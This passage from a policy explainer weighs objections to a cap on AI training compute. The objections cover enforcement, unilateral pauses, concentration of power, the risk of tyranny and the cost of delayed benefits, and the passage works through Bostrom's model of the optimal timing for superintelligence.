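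Existing models could also become more capable by using more compute for inference, which Belrose notes would get cheaper with better hardware. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference might require clusters so large that inspectors would already be monitoring them. In that case, inspectors would have to check what people were using models for, as well as whether they were training new ones.

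They may have to do this from the start. Barnett would let people run existing models freely because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. If much of that work improves new models, some existing models may already meet his definition. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less, because copies of a permitted model could do part of the forbidden research.

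### If only one country stops

Even perfect compliance with a national cap would leave foreign developers free to continue. Belrose expects the least safety-conscious researchers to join laboratories abroad, perhaps working remotely. Other governments would see a chance to get ahead and spend more on AI.

Leicht has the same concern about the United States. He thinks that if it paused alone, the money, chips and researchers would gradually regroup in other countries, possibly outside democratic control. An international agreement might have the same result if it left out even one country willing to host them.

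The strength of this objection depends on how long the pause lasts. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up if the United States stopped. A three-month cap would therefore slow frontier development without letting anyone else take the lead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive when the leading developer chooses it, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends as competitors catch up. He adds that the lead is currently only a few months. The objection would apply in full to a national cap lasting several years.

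In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop the construction of data centres in the United States and restrict chip exports. It limits hardware instead of training runs, so it should create less overhang at home than a training cap. Leicht objects that the bill does not address the chips already abroad or the possibility that chipmaking will move to other countries.

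He also thinks American politics would produce a national ban rather than an international one. Supporters of a pause include people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and each of these groups has a larger lobby than people worried about catastrophe. Politicians facing an election could pass a domestic ban, claim a victory and leave the treaty for later. That possibility gives safety advocates a good reason to be careful about which bills they support, but it doesn't show that an international cap would fail if countries agreed to one.

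A cap might also move work from companies to the armed forces. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could lead to more destructive uses of AI, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. An international cap would have the same weakness if its members exempted their own military programmes.

### Who would gain power

An exemption would also give whoever received it a large advantage. If one government laboratory could keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year while everyone else stopped, it could use 25 times as much as any competitor after two years. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how a government might make such a lead permanent by using its own AI to watch other developers, stay ahead of them and decide who may use advanced systems. He would divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and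 between the government and outside organisations.

A cap without exemptions would avoid this danger, since nobody could train a stronger model. It would still protect the companies already ahead. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI could keep selling Astra, while a new company would have to build a competitor with a small fraction of the compute used to train today's leading models.

A cap would also give power to the people who enforce it. Belrose opposes even a global pause that worked, because she thinks the institutions behind it would make permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarian government among the ways a pause could go wrong.

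The risk that enforcing a cap leads to tyranny depends on how much the enforcers have to monitor. A short cap on the largest runs would require them to monitor a limited number of data centres, which seems unlikely to lead to tyranny. If the cap lasted for decades, they might have to monitor small computers and many researchers as training methods improved. Tyranny is also a risk without a cap, since a company or government that reached superintelligence first could become extremely powerful.

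A temporary cap could become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares the decision to end one with getting into cold water, because a person can always wait a little longer. The people in charge might also be mostly young and healthy, and so in no hurry to get the medical advances that AI might bring. A law could set an expiry date to prevent this, but a fixed date would make the cap more likely to end before the safety research had succeeded.

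### What people would lose by waiting

The most basic objection to any cap is that it delays the benefits of better AI. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest example, people now have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence would either kill everyone or raise this to 1,400 years. Developing it at once then increases average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

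That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it. His next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after success, and r the rate at which the risk falls, people should wait until the risk has dropped to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, this gives the following waiting times.

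| Risk at the start | Risk falls 2 per cent a year | Risk falls 10 per cent a year | Risk falls 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | None | None | 7 months |
| 20 per cent | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 per cent | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait may be enough if research is very successful, so the longest waits come when research is moderately successful. The table also shows why people who agree about the value of long life can disagree about a cap: they may have different estimates of the risk and of how quickly research would reduce it.

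The model's death rate is too high, which makes a short delay look more harmful than it is. The model uses a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 per cent of the world's 8 billion people a year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a two-year delay is worthwhile at the model's rate only if it reduces the risk to about 16 per cent or less. At the actual rate, a reduction to about 19 per cent is enough.

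A training cap would also delay only some of the benefits. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine, and people could keep using them. The loss would be greatest if only much stronger models could make the medical advances Bostrom hopes for, or if such models were needed to defend against dangers that already exist.

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now. A critic on LessWrong complained that the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem and that people would quote it to argue for speeding up AI. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral view by itself, but thought it worth examining as part of a fuller one. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay of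 a few years would do them very little harm.
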